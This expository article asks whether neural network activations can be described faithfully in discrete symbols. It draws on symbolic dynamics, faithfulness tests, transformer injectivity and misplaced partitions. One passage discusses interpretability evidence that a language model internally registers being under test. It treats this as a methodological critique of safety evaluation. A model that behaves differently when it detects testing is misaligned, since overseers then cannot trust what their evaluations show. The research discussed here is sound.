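# Can the continuous activity of neural networks be described faithfully in discrete symbols?

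## What does it mean to describe a neural network's activity in symbols?

A symbolic description of a neural network describes its internal activity using a limited set of separate items, such as states, concepts or rules. The network computes with lists of real numbers, which can vary continuously. People who study networks mostly report their findings in symbols, saying, for example, that one network has a state for "inside a quotation" or that another represents Texas. To translate the numbers into symbols, they must decide which numerical differences count and which to ignore. Mathematicians have studied such decisions since the end of the nineteenth century, in the field now called symbolic dynamics, which describes a moving system by the sequence of regions it visits. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens between a network's input and its output, face the same decision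 with much larger systems.

### Vectors, layers and states

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list on. The list at one layer and one moment is the activation vector, also called the network's state. A vector of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of three as a point in a room. Vectors in real networks are far longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of language models from Meta, the smallest of which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the largest 126 layers and vectors of 16,384. Nobody can draw a space with that many dimensions, but the formulas for distance and direction are the same as on paper.

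Networks differ in what they carry over from one moment to the next. A plain feedforward network carries over nothing, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats it as the degenerate case, a memoryless map from input to output. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running vector h, which it updates by a fixed rule, hₙ = g(hₙ₋₁, aₙ), where aₙ is the newest item. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, produces one vector per token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at each layer instead of keeping a single running vector. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain that the input "Dogs jump." typically gives three vectors at every layer, each of which can draw on the tokens before it. So "the state" has a fairly clear meaning in a recurrent network, but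 in a transformer the investigator has to pick a layer and a token. For their first experiments on language models, McCoy and colleagues picked the full stop, hypothesizing that information about the whole sentence collects there.

### Partitions, cells and symbols

If a recurrent network's state consists of only two numbers, each state is a point on a plane, and each new input moves the point. To describe this movement in symbols, we divide the plane into regions that do not overlap and leave no gaps. The division is called a partition, the regions are its cells, and the label on each cell is a symbol. If the point lands in A, then twice in B, then in A again and then in C, those five steps become the string ABBAC. In this description, all points in B count as the same, however far apart they are, while even a tiny step across a border counts as a change.

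Describing a network's continuous activity in symbols normally loses information, as the notebook entry *Symbolic Dynamics* (2001) observes, because it reduces a continuous range of values to a handful of labels. The exceptions are generating partitions, for which the infinite string of symbols identifies the exact state for all but a set of states of measure zero (a set too thin to have any area).

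Sometimes the pattern of activity suggests how to divide it into cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines recurrent networks that had learned to imitate a random source with a few hidden states. The networks' trajectories lingered in distinct slow regions, with transition regions in between. Each slow region is an obvious candidate for a cell. But a partition must also cover the transition regions, and the slow regions do not determine where the borders there should go.

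### Three kinds of discrete description

The simplest symbolic description puts each vector in exactly one cell. Drawing the cell borders by hand is impractical in thousands of dimensions, so a common method uses a codebook, a short list of reference vectors, and labels each activation vector with its nearest entry. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) applies this method with an eight-entry codebook to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting hidden parts of a clip. This divides the whole space into eight cells, so a clip becomes a sequence of symbols drawn from a set of eight.

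A dictionary of features works differently, because several entries can apply to one vector at once. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, often as a direction in activation space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, which it finds with a sparse autoencoder (a model that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries of a large dictionary). McCoy and colleagues give a toy example in two dimensions, where "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3], "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and together they give [2.6, 1.5]. Standard sparse autoencoders, however, use weighted sums. With "dogs" at half strength the result is [1.6, 1.65], and every other strength gives another point. The description therefore combines discrete names with continuous amounts. Describing a feature as simply present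 or absent requires a threshold, which is again a border between cells. Thirty features, each with an on/off threshold, would allow more than a billion combinations.

Neither description, as it stands, captures how elements are arranged. Adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Descriptions as symbol structures therefore specify which element fills which position, such as cats as subject and dogs as object. McCoy and colleagues use tensor product representations, vectors that encode a structure by binding each element to its position and adding the results. If such a description is correct, a vector that looks like an unstructured list of numbers is, to a close approximation, an encoded sentence or list whose parts an investigator can read out and swap.

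### Four tests of faithfulness

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. It also gives the usual difficulty, which is that nobody knows the true process for complex models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that faithfulness is still well-defined and that an explanation has to be open to refutation. Four tests can refute an explanation. They have different requirements, and an explanation that passes one may fail the others.

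The **reconstruction test** asks whether someone could recover the original state from the symbols alone. A common score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the real vector, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average vector and E the mean over many cases. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a method that scores about 0.6 to 0.8. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a few English phrases, and a second copy turns the phrases back into a vector. Their objection is that a phrase can contain enough information to single out a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. A library shelf mark picks out one book perfectly well without telling anyone the plot. *Scaling Inherently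 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same complaint about sparse autoencoders: success at rebuilding a vector does not establish what causal role its parts have.

The **closure test** asks whether the symbols predict their own successors without a look back at the vectors. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, states the condition exactly. Write X for the detailed states and Z for the symbols. Closure holds when

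I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowledge of one thing gives about another. Once the past symbols are known, the past vectors add nothing. (For a network that receives input, the comparison has to supply the same input on both sides.) Rosas tried this on Hopfield networks, simple recurrent networks that settle into stored patterns. His had 20 × 20 units and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings of states that followed the symmetries of the stored patterns predicted their own condition 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of cells.

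Closure is easy to achieve if it is the only requirement. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world* that a constant label satisfies it, since a symbol that never changes is perfectly predictable. So does a label that records only a component of pure noise, because neither the label's past nor the detailed past helps predict its next value.

The **replacement test** checks whether the network still gives the same output when the description's version of a vector replaces the real one. McCoy and colleagues built vectors from a symbolic formula, fed them to the part of the network that produces the answer, and counted how often the whole answer came out right. A pass means that the description contains what the network needs, but it may also contain more. McCoy and colleagues note that a description with finer position labels than the network uses would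 pass just as well. Replacement also disturbs the network it is meant to measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that supposedly do a given job. The standard practice is to score a circuit by how well the network's outputs are preserved when other signals replace everything outside it. The paper's controlled edits produced pairs of equally large circuits in which the better-scoring circuit reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well.

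In the **intervention test**, the investigator changes the part of the network matched to a symbol and checks whether the output changes as the symbolic description predicts. Šekrst and Geld use an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas reading had been wrong, the experiment could have exposed the error. However, the features came from a substitute model that imitates the original, and only the effect on the output was measured in the original.

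### A network with two numbers

A small invented network shows that the tests can give different results. Its state is a pair of numbers (x, y), which both start between 0 and 1 in every run. Both numbers change sign at every step, so (0.3, 0.8) becomes (−0.3, −0.8) and then changes back. The output is "tick" when x is positive and "tock" when x is negative, and y has no effect on the output.

Suppose we divide the sheet along the vertical line x = 0 and label the halves R and L. The symbols run R, L, R, L, so each one determines the next and the description passes the closure test. It also passes the replacement test, because the ticking continues unchanged when we replace every state in R with (0.5, 0.5) and every state in L with (−0.5, −0.5). Reversing the sign of x by hand switches the output, as it should. Reconstruction fails however long we observe the system, because runs from (0.3,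 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) produce the same symbols forever. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose, since predicting the ticking doesn't require the lost digits.

We could instead divide the sheet along the horizontal line y = 0, with U above and D below. In an undisturbed run, x and y always have the same sign, so U appears exactly where R did, and the results for closure, replacement and reconstruction are the same. If we then change only y, from (0.3, 0.8) to (0.3, −0.8), the symbol changes from U to D. In undisturbed runs D always occurs with "tock", but here the output is still "tick". U and D therefore track y, which varies with the cause of the output but is not the cause. No record of undisturbed runs, however long, could have shown this.

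### Are networks not discrete already?

Neural networks run on digital machines, which store every number in a fixed number of bits, so their activity is already discrete. Famous proofs show that recurrent networks can compute whatever a general-purpose computer can, but these proofs rely on infinite precision, as *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) stresses; with finite precision, a simple recurrent network has finitely many states. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) states that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them as it reads symbols.

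That number can be impractically large. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in a 16-bit format, so one of its 4,096-number vectors takes up 65,536 bits and has up to 2^65,536 possible values, a number with 19,729 digits. An automaton for a recurrent network of the same width would need up to that many states. It would pass all four tests, since it leaves nothing out, but it would be useless because its transition table would not fit in any possible memory and the network already describes the same behaviour more briefly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) makes this point with a recurrent network of two on/off units, whose automaton has four states. Each further unit can double the number of states while enlarging the network only slightly.

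Exact states also make poor symbols because they separate cases that we would want to group. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compares prompts that have the same correct answer and differ only in whether an arrow or a colon separates the question from the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors at the arrow and the colon were never identical. For translation prompts, the smallest distance between them was 0.694 at the first layer and 4.202 at the last. If each exact vector were its own symbol, the two prompts would get different symbols, and no rule about one would apply to the other.

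In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote of machines that jump from one definite state to another: "Strictly speaking there are no such machines. Everything really moves continuously." A light switch passes through intermediate positions, so treating it as either on or off is a convenient fiction. The fiction works because the states are far enough apart that no one confuses them, and because small errors do not grow. The bits in a computer are likewise cells in a continuous space of voltages, and engineers built the hardware so that those cells would pass the closure test. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 possible states, fewer than the number of combined values three Llama vectors can take. Nobody would explain one of its programs by listing those states. The cells useful for explanation are much coarser, and knowing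 that the machine has finite precision does not help to locate them.

### What a claim about concepts presupposes

Claims that a network has or lacks a concept depend on a choice of cells or features that often goes unstated. Šekrst and Geld examine the claim that a model believes it is being tested, which matters for safety testing. The evidence came from English descriptions of activation vectors and from three checks. The method's developers compared test transcripts with transcripts of ordinary use, pushed the model's activity towards and away from the supposed belief, and edited prompts to make them more realistic. The measure moved as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that responded to artificial wording or to the typical layout of a benchmark would have produced the same results. The checks support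 a partition with two cells, one for test-like prompts and one for the rest. Labelling the first cell "believes it is being tested" requires a finer partition that puts this belief and mere artificiality in different cells, and the checks did not test such a partition.

Claims that a network lacks a sharp distinction have the same weakness. Liu's eight symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits about which kind of action a video showed. That is 1.2 to 3.9 per cent of the three bits that eight symbols can carry, though the fairer comparison is with the one bit needed to distinguish two kinds of action, which gives 4 to 12 per cent. Liu concludes that V-JEPA 2 encodes such differences as matters of degree, without sharp boundaries between categories. Yet only five of the eight symbols were in use, and the same model reaches 77.3 per cent accuracy on a standard test of motion recognition.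 The low figures could result from how the model represents actions or from where the regions assigned to those five symbols happened to lie, and the symbols alone are not enough to tell which.

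## When does dividing a continuous space into cells lose nothing?

Dividing a space into cells loses nothing when the sequence of cells a state visits distinguishes it from every other state. If each cell is labeled with a symbol, one symbol is rarely enough to identify a state, since a cell usually contains infinitely many. But the system produces another symbol at every step, and under the right conditions the whole sequence contains as much information as the exact starting numbers. Mathematicians have worked out such conditions for systems that apply one fixed rule repeatedly, but neural networks meet only some of them.

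### The doubling map

The standard example is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, then 0.6 again, and the cycle repeats. If we cut the interval at 1/2 and label the left half 0 and the right half 1, the labels for this sequence are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., which are the binary digits of 0.3. They match because a number's first binary digit is 1 when the number is at least 1/2, and each doubling moves the next digit into first place.

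The first symbol confines x to an interval of length 1/2, and each further symbol halves the interval, so n symbols fix x to within 2⁻ⁿ. In the example, the first four symbols place x between 0.25 and 0.3125, and the first ten place it between about 0.2998 and 0.3008. The method works because the map stretches small differences, so two starting points a millionth apart must differ somewhere in their first twenty symbols.

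Most numbers have only one binary sequence, but a few have two, which is a harmless ambiguity. One half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111… in binary, just as 1 is also 0.999… in decimals. Adler explains in *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions* that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable because an interval is connected and the space of infinite symbol sequences is not, so no continuous one-to-one match between them exists.

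In this example, a very coarse reading, repeated often enough, gives the same information as one exact reading. Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems*, treat such interval maps as a rigorous case of how forecasters generally use a history of partial observations to make up for the details each observation misses.

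However, while n symbols tell us where the run started to within 2⁻ⁿ, they tell us only which half of the interval it is in now. To locate the current state more precisely, we need later symbols.

### Generating and Markov partitions

The cut at 1/2 gives a generating partition. In Adler's definition, a partition is generating if the largest set of states sharing the same symbols from n steps back to n steps ahead shrinks to a point as n grows. The definition used in probability theory ignores a set of states of measure zero. Past symbols are available only if the map is invertible, meaning that each state has exactly one predecessor. The doubling map is not invertible (0.1 and 0.6 both go to 0.2), but its future symbols alone are enough to identify the state.

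Adler also gives a simple sufficient condition for a partition to be generating. An invertible map is expansive if there is some distance c such that any two different states are at least c apart at some time, past or future. For an expansive map, every partition with cells of diameter less than c is generating. Two states that share all their symbols are always in the same cell, so they are never c apart and must be the same state.

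A Markov partition meets a different requirement. If each step in a list of cells is possible on its own, some run of the system must follow the whole list. The sequences the system can produce are then exactly the paths through a graph with one node per cell and an arrow for each possible transition. One way to meet the requirement is for the map to carry each cell onto one or more whole cells. The doubling map cut at 1/2 does this because it stretches each half over the whole interval, so every sequence of 0s and 1s occurs.

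Neither property implies the other. In the ticking network described earlier, the map carries the right half of the states exactly onto the left half and back again. The partition into halves is therefore Markov, but it is not generating, since every run that starts on the right has the same symbols. Cutting the doubling map's interval at 0.5 and 0.7 gives a partition that is generating but not Markov. Call its cells A, B and C from left to right. The partition is generating because A means that the next binary digit is 0, and B or C means that it is 1. It is not Markov because the map carries B onto the numbers from 0 to 0.4, which cover only part of A. The transitions B to A, A to C and C to C all occur, so a graph of single transitions would allow the sequence BACC, but no run produces it. For example, a run that starts from 0.69 goes to 0.38, 0.76 and then 0.52, which is in B.

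(Usage varies. Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015), in *Causation Entropy from Symbolic Representations of Dynamical Systems*, count Markov partitions as a special case of generating ones. Here the two properties are separate, as in Adler.)

A partition can be both generating and Markov and still fail the closure test. It fails if knowing past vectors would improve a prediction made from past symbols. Suppose the starting point of the doubling map is chosen at random, with all values equally likely. The symbols then behave like fair coin tosses, so past symbols give no information about the next one. The exact state one step ago, however, determines all later symbols. This partition is generating and Markov, but it fails the closure test as badly as possible. The full symbol sequence determines the starting point, but the past symbols don't contain the part of the state that determines the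 next symbol.

### Three theorems and their conditions

The **Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem** concerns the entropy rate, the average new information per symbol. For a given partition, the entropy rate is the limit of Hₙ/n as n grows, where Hₙ is the entropy, in bits, of the first n symbols. Intuitively, an observer who knows only the current cell is uncertain about the cells to come, and the entropy rate measures how fast that uncertainty grows with time (*Measuring Complexity in Cantor Dynamics*, 2016). Different partitions of one system can have different rates, and the system's entropy is the least upper bound of the rates over all partitions.

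By the theorem, a generating partition attains this bound if the rule is fixed and leaves the probability distribution over states unchanged. *Gibbs measures on Subshifts* (2020) specifies that the partition must also have finite entropy, which any partition with finitely many cells does. We can therefore calculate the entropy from one generating partition instead of trying every partition. For the doubling map with uniformly distributed states, the 2ⁿ possible strings of n symbols are equally likely, so Hₙ = n and the entropy is 1 bit per step.

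**Krieger's theorem** guarantees a generating partition with finitely many cells for every map that is invertible, has finite entropy and is ergodic. Ergodic means that the space does not split into two parts, each of positive probability, that the map keeps separate. For an entropy of h bits per step, ⌊2ʰ⌋ + 1 cells are enough, according to *Complementability and maximality in different contexts* (2018), so a map with an entropy of 1.5 bits needs no more than three. The same work cites an older theorem of Rohlin, which requires only that the map is invertible and that almost no state ever returns exactly to itself, but the partition may then need infinitely many cells.

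Krieger's proof shows that the cells exist but not how to find them. *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) notes that Smorodinsky and Denker later supplied methods for constructing them when the map also has no repeating states. The theorem allows the cells to be any sets to which the distribution assigns a probability, however scattered, so they need not be regions that a person would recognise or could describe briefly.

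The **Sinai–Bowen result** gives much better cells but covers a narrower class of systems. It applies to smooth invertible maps that are hyperbolic, meaning that at each point they stretch some directions and shrink all the others, by factors that stay clear of 1. Adler works through an example on a square whose opposite edges are joined, (x, y) → (x + y mod 1, x). It stretches one direction by a factor of about 1.618 and shrinks another by about 0.618. Three rectangles with sides along these two directions form a Markov partition. The image of one rectangle may cover only a strip of another, but the strip always runs the whole way across in the stretched direction, so every path through the graph is possible. Knowing the symbols for n steps forward and backward in time narrows the state to a region whose diameter is at most a constant times 0.618ⁿ, so the partition is also generating. The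 entropy of this map is log₂ 1.618, about 0.69 bits, so by Krieger's bound two cells would be enough to identify the states, although the bound doesn't specify which two.

*Uniform Hyperbolicity and Symbolic Dynamics* (2026) traces the general result to Sinai, who proved it in 1968 for maps that are hyperbolic on the whole space, and to Bowen, who extended it in 1970 to maps that are hyperbolic only on the part of the space to which states keep returning. Each of the pieces that make up this part has Markov partitions with cells as small as we like. Hyperbolic maps are expansive there, so by Adler's condition, a Markov partition with small enough cells is also generating. The result does not cover states still on their way to these pieces.

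### Full entropy does not prove that nothing was lost

By the Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem, a generating partition attains the system's full entropy. The converse is false, since the doubling map has partitions that attain full entropy without being generating. An entropy rate can be estimated from data, but finding that it equals the full entropy is not enough to establish that a partition is generating.

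Let the symbol be the exclusive-or of the first two binary digits of x, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The cell for 1 contains the numbers from 1/4 to 3/4, and the cell for 0 contains the rest. Starting from 0.3, the symbols are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and starting from 0.7 they are the same. This happens because replacing x with 1 − x flips every binary digit, which does not change whether neighbouring digits differ. So x and 1 − x give the same sequence forever, and the partition is not generating.

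Its entropy rate is still 1 bit per step, the most this system allows. The first n symbols depend on n + 1 binary digits, which can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ equally likely strings. Each symbol string comes from exactly two of these, one with the 0s and 1s of the other swapped. So there are 2ⁿ equally likely symbol strings, and Hₙ is n bits. The partition is also Markov, because the map carries each of the two cells onto the whole interval.

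The symbols lose only one bit, because anyone who knew the first digit could work out the rest from the exclusive-ors. Divided by a growing number of steps, that loss approaches zero, so it doesn't show up in any rate. It can still matter in practice. If a network's answer depended on whether x started in the left or the right half, this sequence would give no information about the answer, despite its full entropy.

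### Do networks meet the conditions?

All three theorems concern a system that applies the same rule at every step. A recurrent network does this if its input is constant or absent. When the input varies, the update rule changes with it. We could treat the network and its whole input stream as one system with a single rule, but then a generating partition would have to identify the input stream as well as the network's state.

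A second difficulty is that many useful networks shrink differences between states, whereas the doubling map expands them. Take the rule x → x/2 on the numbers from 0 to 1, and cut at 0.1. A run that starts below 0.1 stays there, and any other run crosses the cut after at most four steps. Infinitely many starting points therefore produce only five different sequences. More cuts would help only a little. If the point on which all runs converge lies inside a cell, so does a small neighbourhood of it, and all states in that neighbourhood have the same future symbols.

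The condition about the convergence point is needed. *Every Borel automorphism without finite invariant measures admits a two-set generator* (2015) shows that two cells are enough to separate all states under a rule like halving on the positive numbers, which exclude the convergence point 0, if past symbols are available as well as future ones. However, finitely many cuts would produce only countably many symbol sequences, so at least one of the two cells must consist of infinitely many pieces, which makes such cells implausible as a network's concepts.

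Halving also shows that the phrase "apart from exceptions of measure zero" can exclude every state but one. The only probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that halving leaves unchanged puts all the probability on the point 0. Under that distribution, every partition is generating, because all other states together have probability zero. The Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem holds, but it has no bearing on how states approach 0. In a network that computes by settling into a resting state, such as a Hopfield network, the computation happens during the approach to that state.

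The theorems require an infinite sequence of symbols produced by repeating a single rule. They don't apply to feedforward networks or the layers of a transformer, because the number of layers is finite and each layer has its own weights. If we divided the activation space at each of the 32 layers of the smallest Llama 3 model into two cells, we could get at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different symbol sequences for one token position.

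### The token prefix is already a lossless code

Shrinking does help in one way, because it lets the symbols a recurrent network has received identify its state. If every update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ < 1, then two copies of the network that start in different states and receive the same n symbols end up at most λⁿ times their original distance apart. The starting state therefore matters less as n grows, and the last n symbols determine the current state more closely.

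In a standard language model, the text is a discrete description that captures the activations exactly, from the first token onward. These models are decoder-only transformers, in which the activation vector at each position depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to that position, called the token prefix. Because the weights do not change while the model runs, anyone with the model and the prefix can recompute every activation vector at every layer.

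The prefix passes three of the four tests. It reconstructs each vector perfectly. It passes the closure test because vectors computed from the prefix cannot contain information about later tokens that the prefix lacks. Replacing a vector with the one recomputed from the prefix changes nothing. The prefix falls short on the intervention test because an edited vector will usually match no prefix, and then the description makes no prediction.

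### Can the text be recovered from the vectors?

Whether the code also works in the other direction is less obvious. Many operations inside a transformer merge different vectors. Normalisation, for example, largely removes differences in overall size. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts nevertheless produce different vectors at the last token, with probability one. (A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective.)

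Their theorem applies to decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length and at least one attention head per block. The components must be real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Common activation functions such as tanh and GELU qualify. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must run for finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

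The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, weights that pass that token's embedding through unchanged separate them. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can copy from the position where they differ to the last position. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, they separate all of them with probability one. Training preserves this, because a gradient step cannot map a set of weights with positive measure to a set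 of measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for different prompts that produce the same vector. They compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from its vectors one token at a time. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until the result matches the observed vector, then does the same for each later token. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, without error, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the algorithm did not depend on guessing plausible text.

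The algorithm uses the vectors at every position of the prompt, so at each step it has only one unknown token to find. But the theorem implies that the last vector alone would be enough in principle to recover the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing this to future work.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) shows that a transformer can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ inputs of length m at precision ε, where d is the length of the embedding vectors and r limits their size. A cruder count shows that the last vector cannot always identify the prompt. The 16-bit Llama vector discussed earlier has at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors,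 so some prompts must share exactly the same last vector. The searches for collisions do not contradict this, because they covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The prompts that collide may well be strings that nobody would type.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) holds that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, but the disagreement is mostly about which inputs count. Squaring merges −2 and 2 but keeps 1, 2 and 3 apart. Similarly, a transformer merges many of the vectors one could feed into it but keeps apart the comparatively few that come from actual text.

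### A lossless code need not explain anything

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that injectivity gives a sound foundation for probing, the practice of training a small model to read some property from activation vectors. Injectivity does mean that missing information is not the reason a probe fails, at least where rounding has not given different prompts the same vector. But it also makes a probe's success less impressive, because if the last vector identifies the whole prompt, every property of the prompt is in principle readable from it, including whether the third word has an even number of letters. The presence of information in the vector is therefore not evidence that the network uses it.

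The prefix has the same weakness as the exact state when used as a description. It never groups two prompts together, so predicting what the model will do with a new prompt requires running the model. The two-symbol description of the ticking network leaves out nearly all the digits of the state but still gives a rule that applies to new runs.

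## What happens when the boundaries are put in the wrong place?

When a boundary is in the wrong place, different runs of a system can produce the same symbols forever, and quantities calculated from the symbols can be far from their true values. The error does not shrink steadily as the boundary gets closer to its correct position. Researchers studying chaotic systems worked this out around 2000. The same problem underlies a later dispute over neural networks, in which one group measured a loss of information during training and others traced much of it to the bins used for the measurement.

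### A displaced cut in the tent map

Experimenters often turn measurements into symbols by choosing a threshold. With temperatures from a turbulent flow, for instance, they write 0 for every reading below some value and 1 for every reading above it. In *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) say the method is popular because it is intuitive and because generating partitions, whose symbol sequences identify the exact state, are extremely hard to find in chaotic data. To see what an arbitrary threshold does, they applied one to a system whose correct boundary was already known.

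That system is the tent map, x → 1 − 2|x − 1/2|, which doubles any number up to 1/2 and sends any larger x to 2 − 2x. It stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it in half. A cut at the fold, x = 1/2, is generating. Bollt and colleagues moved the cut to 1/2 + d, with d between −1/2 and 1/2, and labelled states below it a and states above it b.

Moving the cut gives some different runs the same symbols because x and 1 − x have the same next value. For example, 0.4 and 0.6 both go to 0.8, so only their current symbols can differ. A cut at 1/2 puts them in different cells, but a cut at 3/8 puts both in b, so their symbol sequences become identical. The same happens to every pair x and 1 − x between 3/8 and 5/8. It also happens to earlier states such as 0.2 and 0.3, which are both in a and lead to 0.4 and 0.6.

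A typical run enters the band between 3/8 and 5/8 on a quarter of its steps, and each visit usually increases the number of other runs that produce the same symbols. The resulting losses of information accumulate and lower the entropy rate, whereas the exclusive-or partition of the doubling map lost one bit over a whole run and kept the full rate.

### Why a worse cut can give a better number

Bollt and colleagues measured the damage with topological entropy, the growth rate of the number of different strings. If Nₙ strings of length n can occur, it is the limit of (log₂ Nₙ)/n as n grows. Unlike the entropy rate, it ignores how often each string occurs. With the cut at 1/2, every string of a's and b's is possible, so Nₙ = 2ⁿ and the topological entropy is 1 bit per step. With the cut at either end of the interval, only one symbol occurs, so the entropy is 0.

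Moving the cut farther from 1/2 merges more pairs, but Bollt and colleagues found that it sometimes raises the entropy. They tried 1,024 positions of the cut, ran the tent map for about a million steps and counted the strings of up to 18 symbols. The entropy fell overall in a pattern like a devil's staircase, a curve with flat steps at many scales, but with rises in some places.

Their explanation is that a string can disappear as the cut moves, then reappear when a different run produces it. For example, the run 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 produces the string abbba when the cut is at 3/8. When the cut is at 5/16, 0.36 is above it, so that run produces bbbba instead, and no other run produces abbba. When the cut reaches 1/4, the run 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 produces abbba. That run produced aabba at 5/16, because 0.26 was below the cut.

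We can calculate the effect on the entropy by splitting each sequence into blocks, each made of one a and the b's that follow it. With the cut at 3/8, a single b between two a's is impossible but every other number of b's can occur. The possible blocks are a, abb, abbb, abbbb and so on, with lengths 1, 3, 4, 5, .... If Nₙ grows like λⁿ, then λ satisfies

1 = 1/λ + 1/λ³ + 1/λ⁴ + 1/λ⁵ + …,

which gives λ ≈ 1.755 and a topological entropy of log₂ 1.755, or about 0.811 bits. With the cut at 5/16, the block abbb is missing as well. Dropping the term 1/λ⁴ gives λ ≈ 1.674 and 0.743 bits. At 1/4 the block returns, and so does the old value.

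| Cut | d | Shortest missing strings | Topological entropy (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 3/8 | −1/8 | aba | 0.811 |
| 5/16 | −3/16 | aba, abbba | 0.743 |
| 1/4 | −1/4 | aba | 0.811 |
| 1/8 | −3/8 | aba, abba | 0.694 |
| 0 | −1/2 | everything except b, bb, bbb, … | 0 |

An experimenter who moved the cut from 1/4 to 5/16 would bring it closer to the correct position and would see the entropy fall. Moving the cut within the range from 3/8 to 2/5 would not change the entropy, because the same strings are possible throughout that range. This is one of the flat steps, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for a sign that the result is robust.

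The cuts at 3/8 and 1/4 allow exactly the same set of sequences, so the two can be distinguished only by how often the symbols occur. The symbol a takes up three eighths of the steps with the cut at 3/8 and a quarter with the cut at 1/4.

### Two dimensions and laboratory data

In one dimension, the correct cuts are at the points where the map folds or jumps, but there is usually no such simple rule in two dimensions. Bollt and colleagues studied the Hénon map, (x, y) → (1.4 − x² + 0.3y, x), a standard chaotic system that stretches and folds a region of the plane. It is hard to partition because it isn't hyperbolic. At some points, the curve along which nearby states spread apart is tangent to the curve along which they converge, so the map has no clearly separate stretching and shrinking directions there. Researchers conjecture that a generating partition follows a zigzag line through the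 most important of these tangencies.

A threshold on y, by contrast, is a straight line. As Bollt and colleagues moved that line, the topological entropy again went up and down in steps. It did much the same for measurements from the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture whose concentrations oscillate. The proofs cover only the tent map, so the evidence for the other two systems is numerical. A longer paper, *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?* (2001), says the loss of entropy is sometimes extreme and stresses how many different runs can share one symbol sequence.

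### Searching for the correct cuts in data

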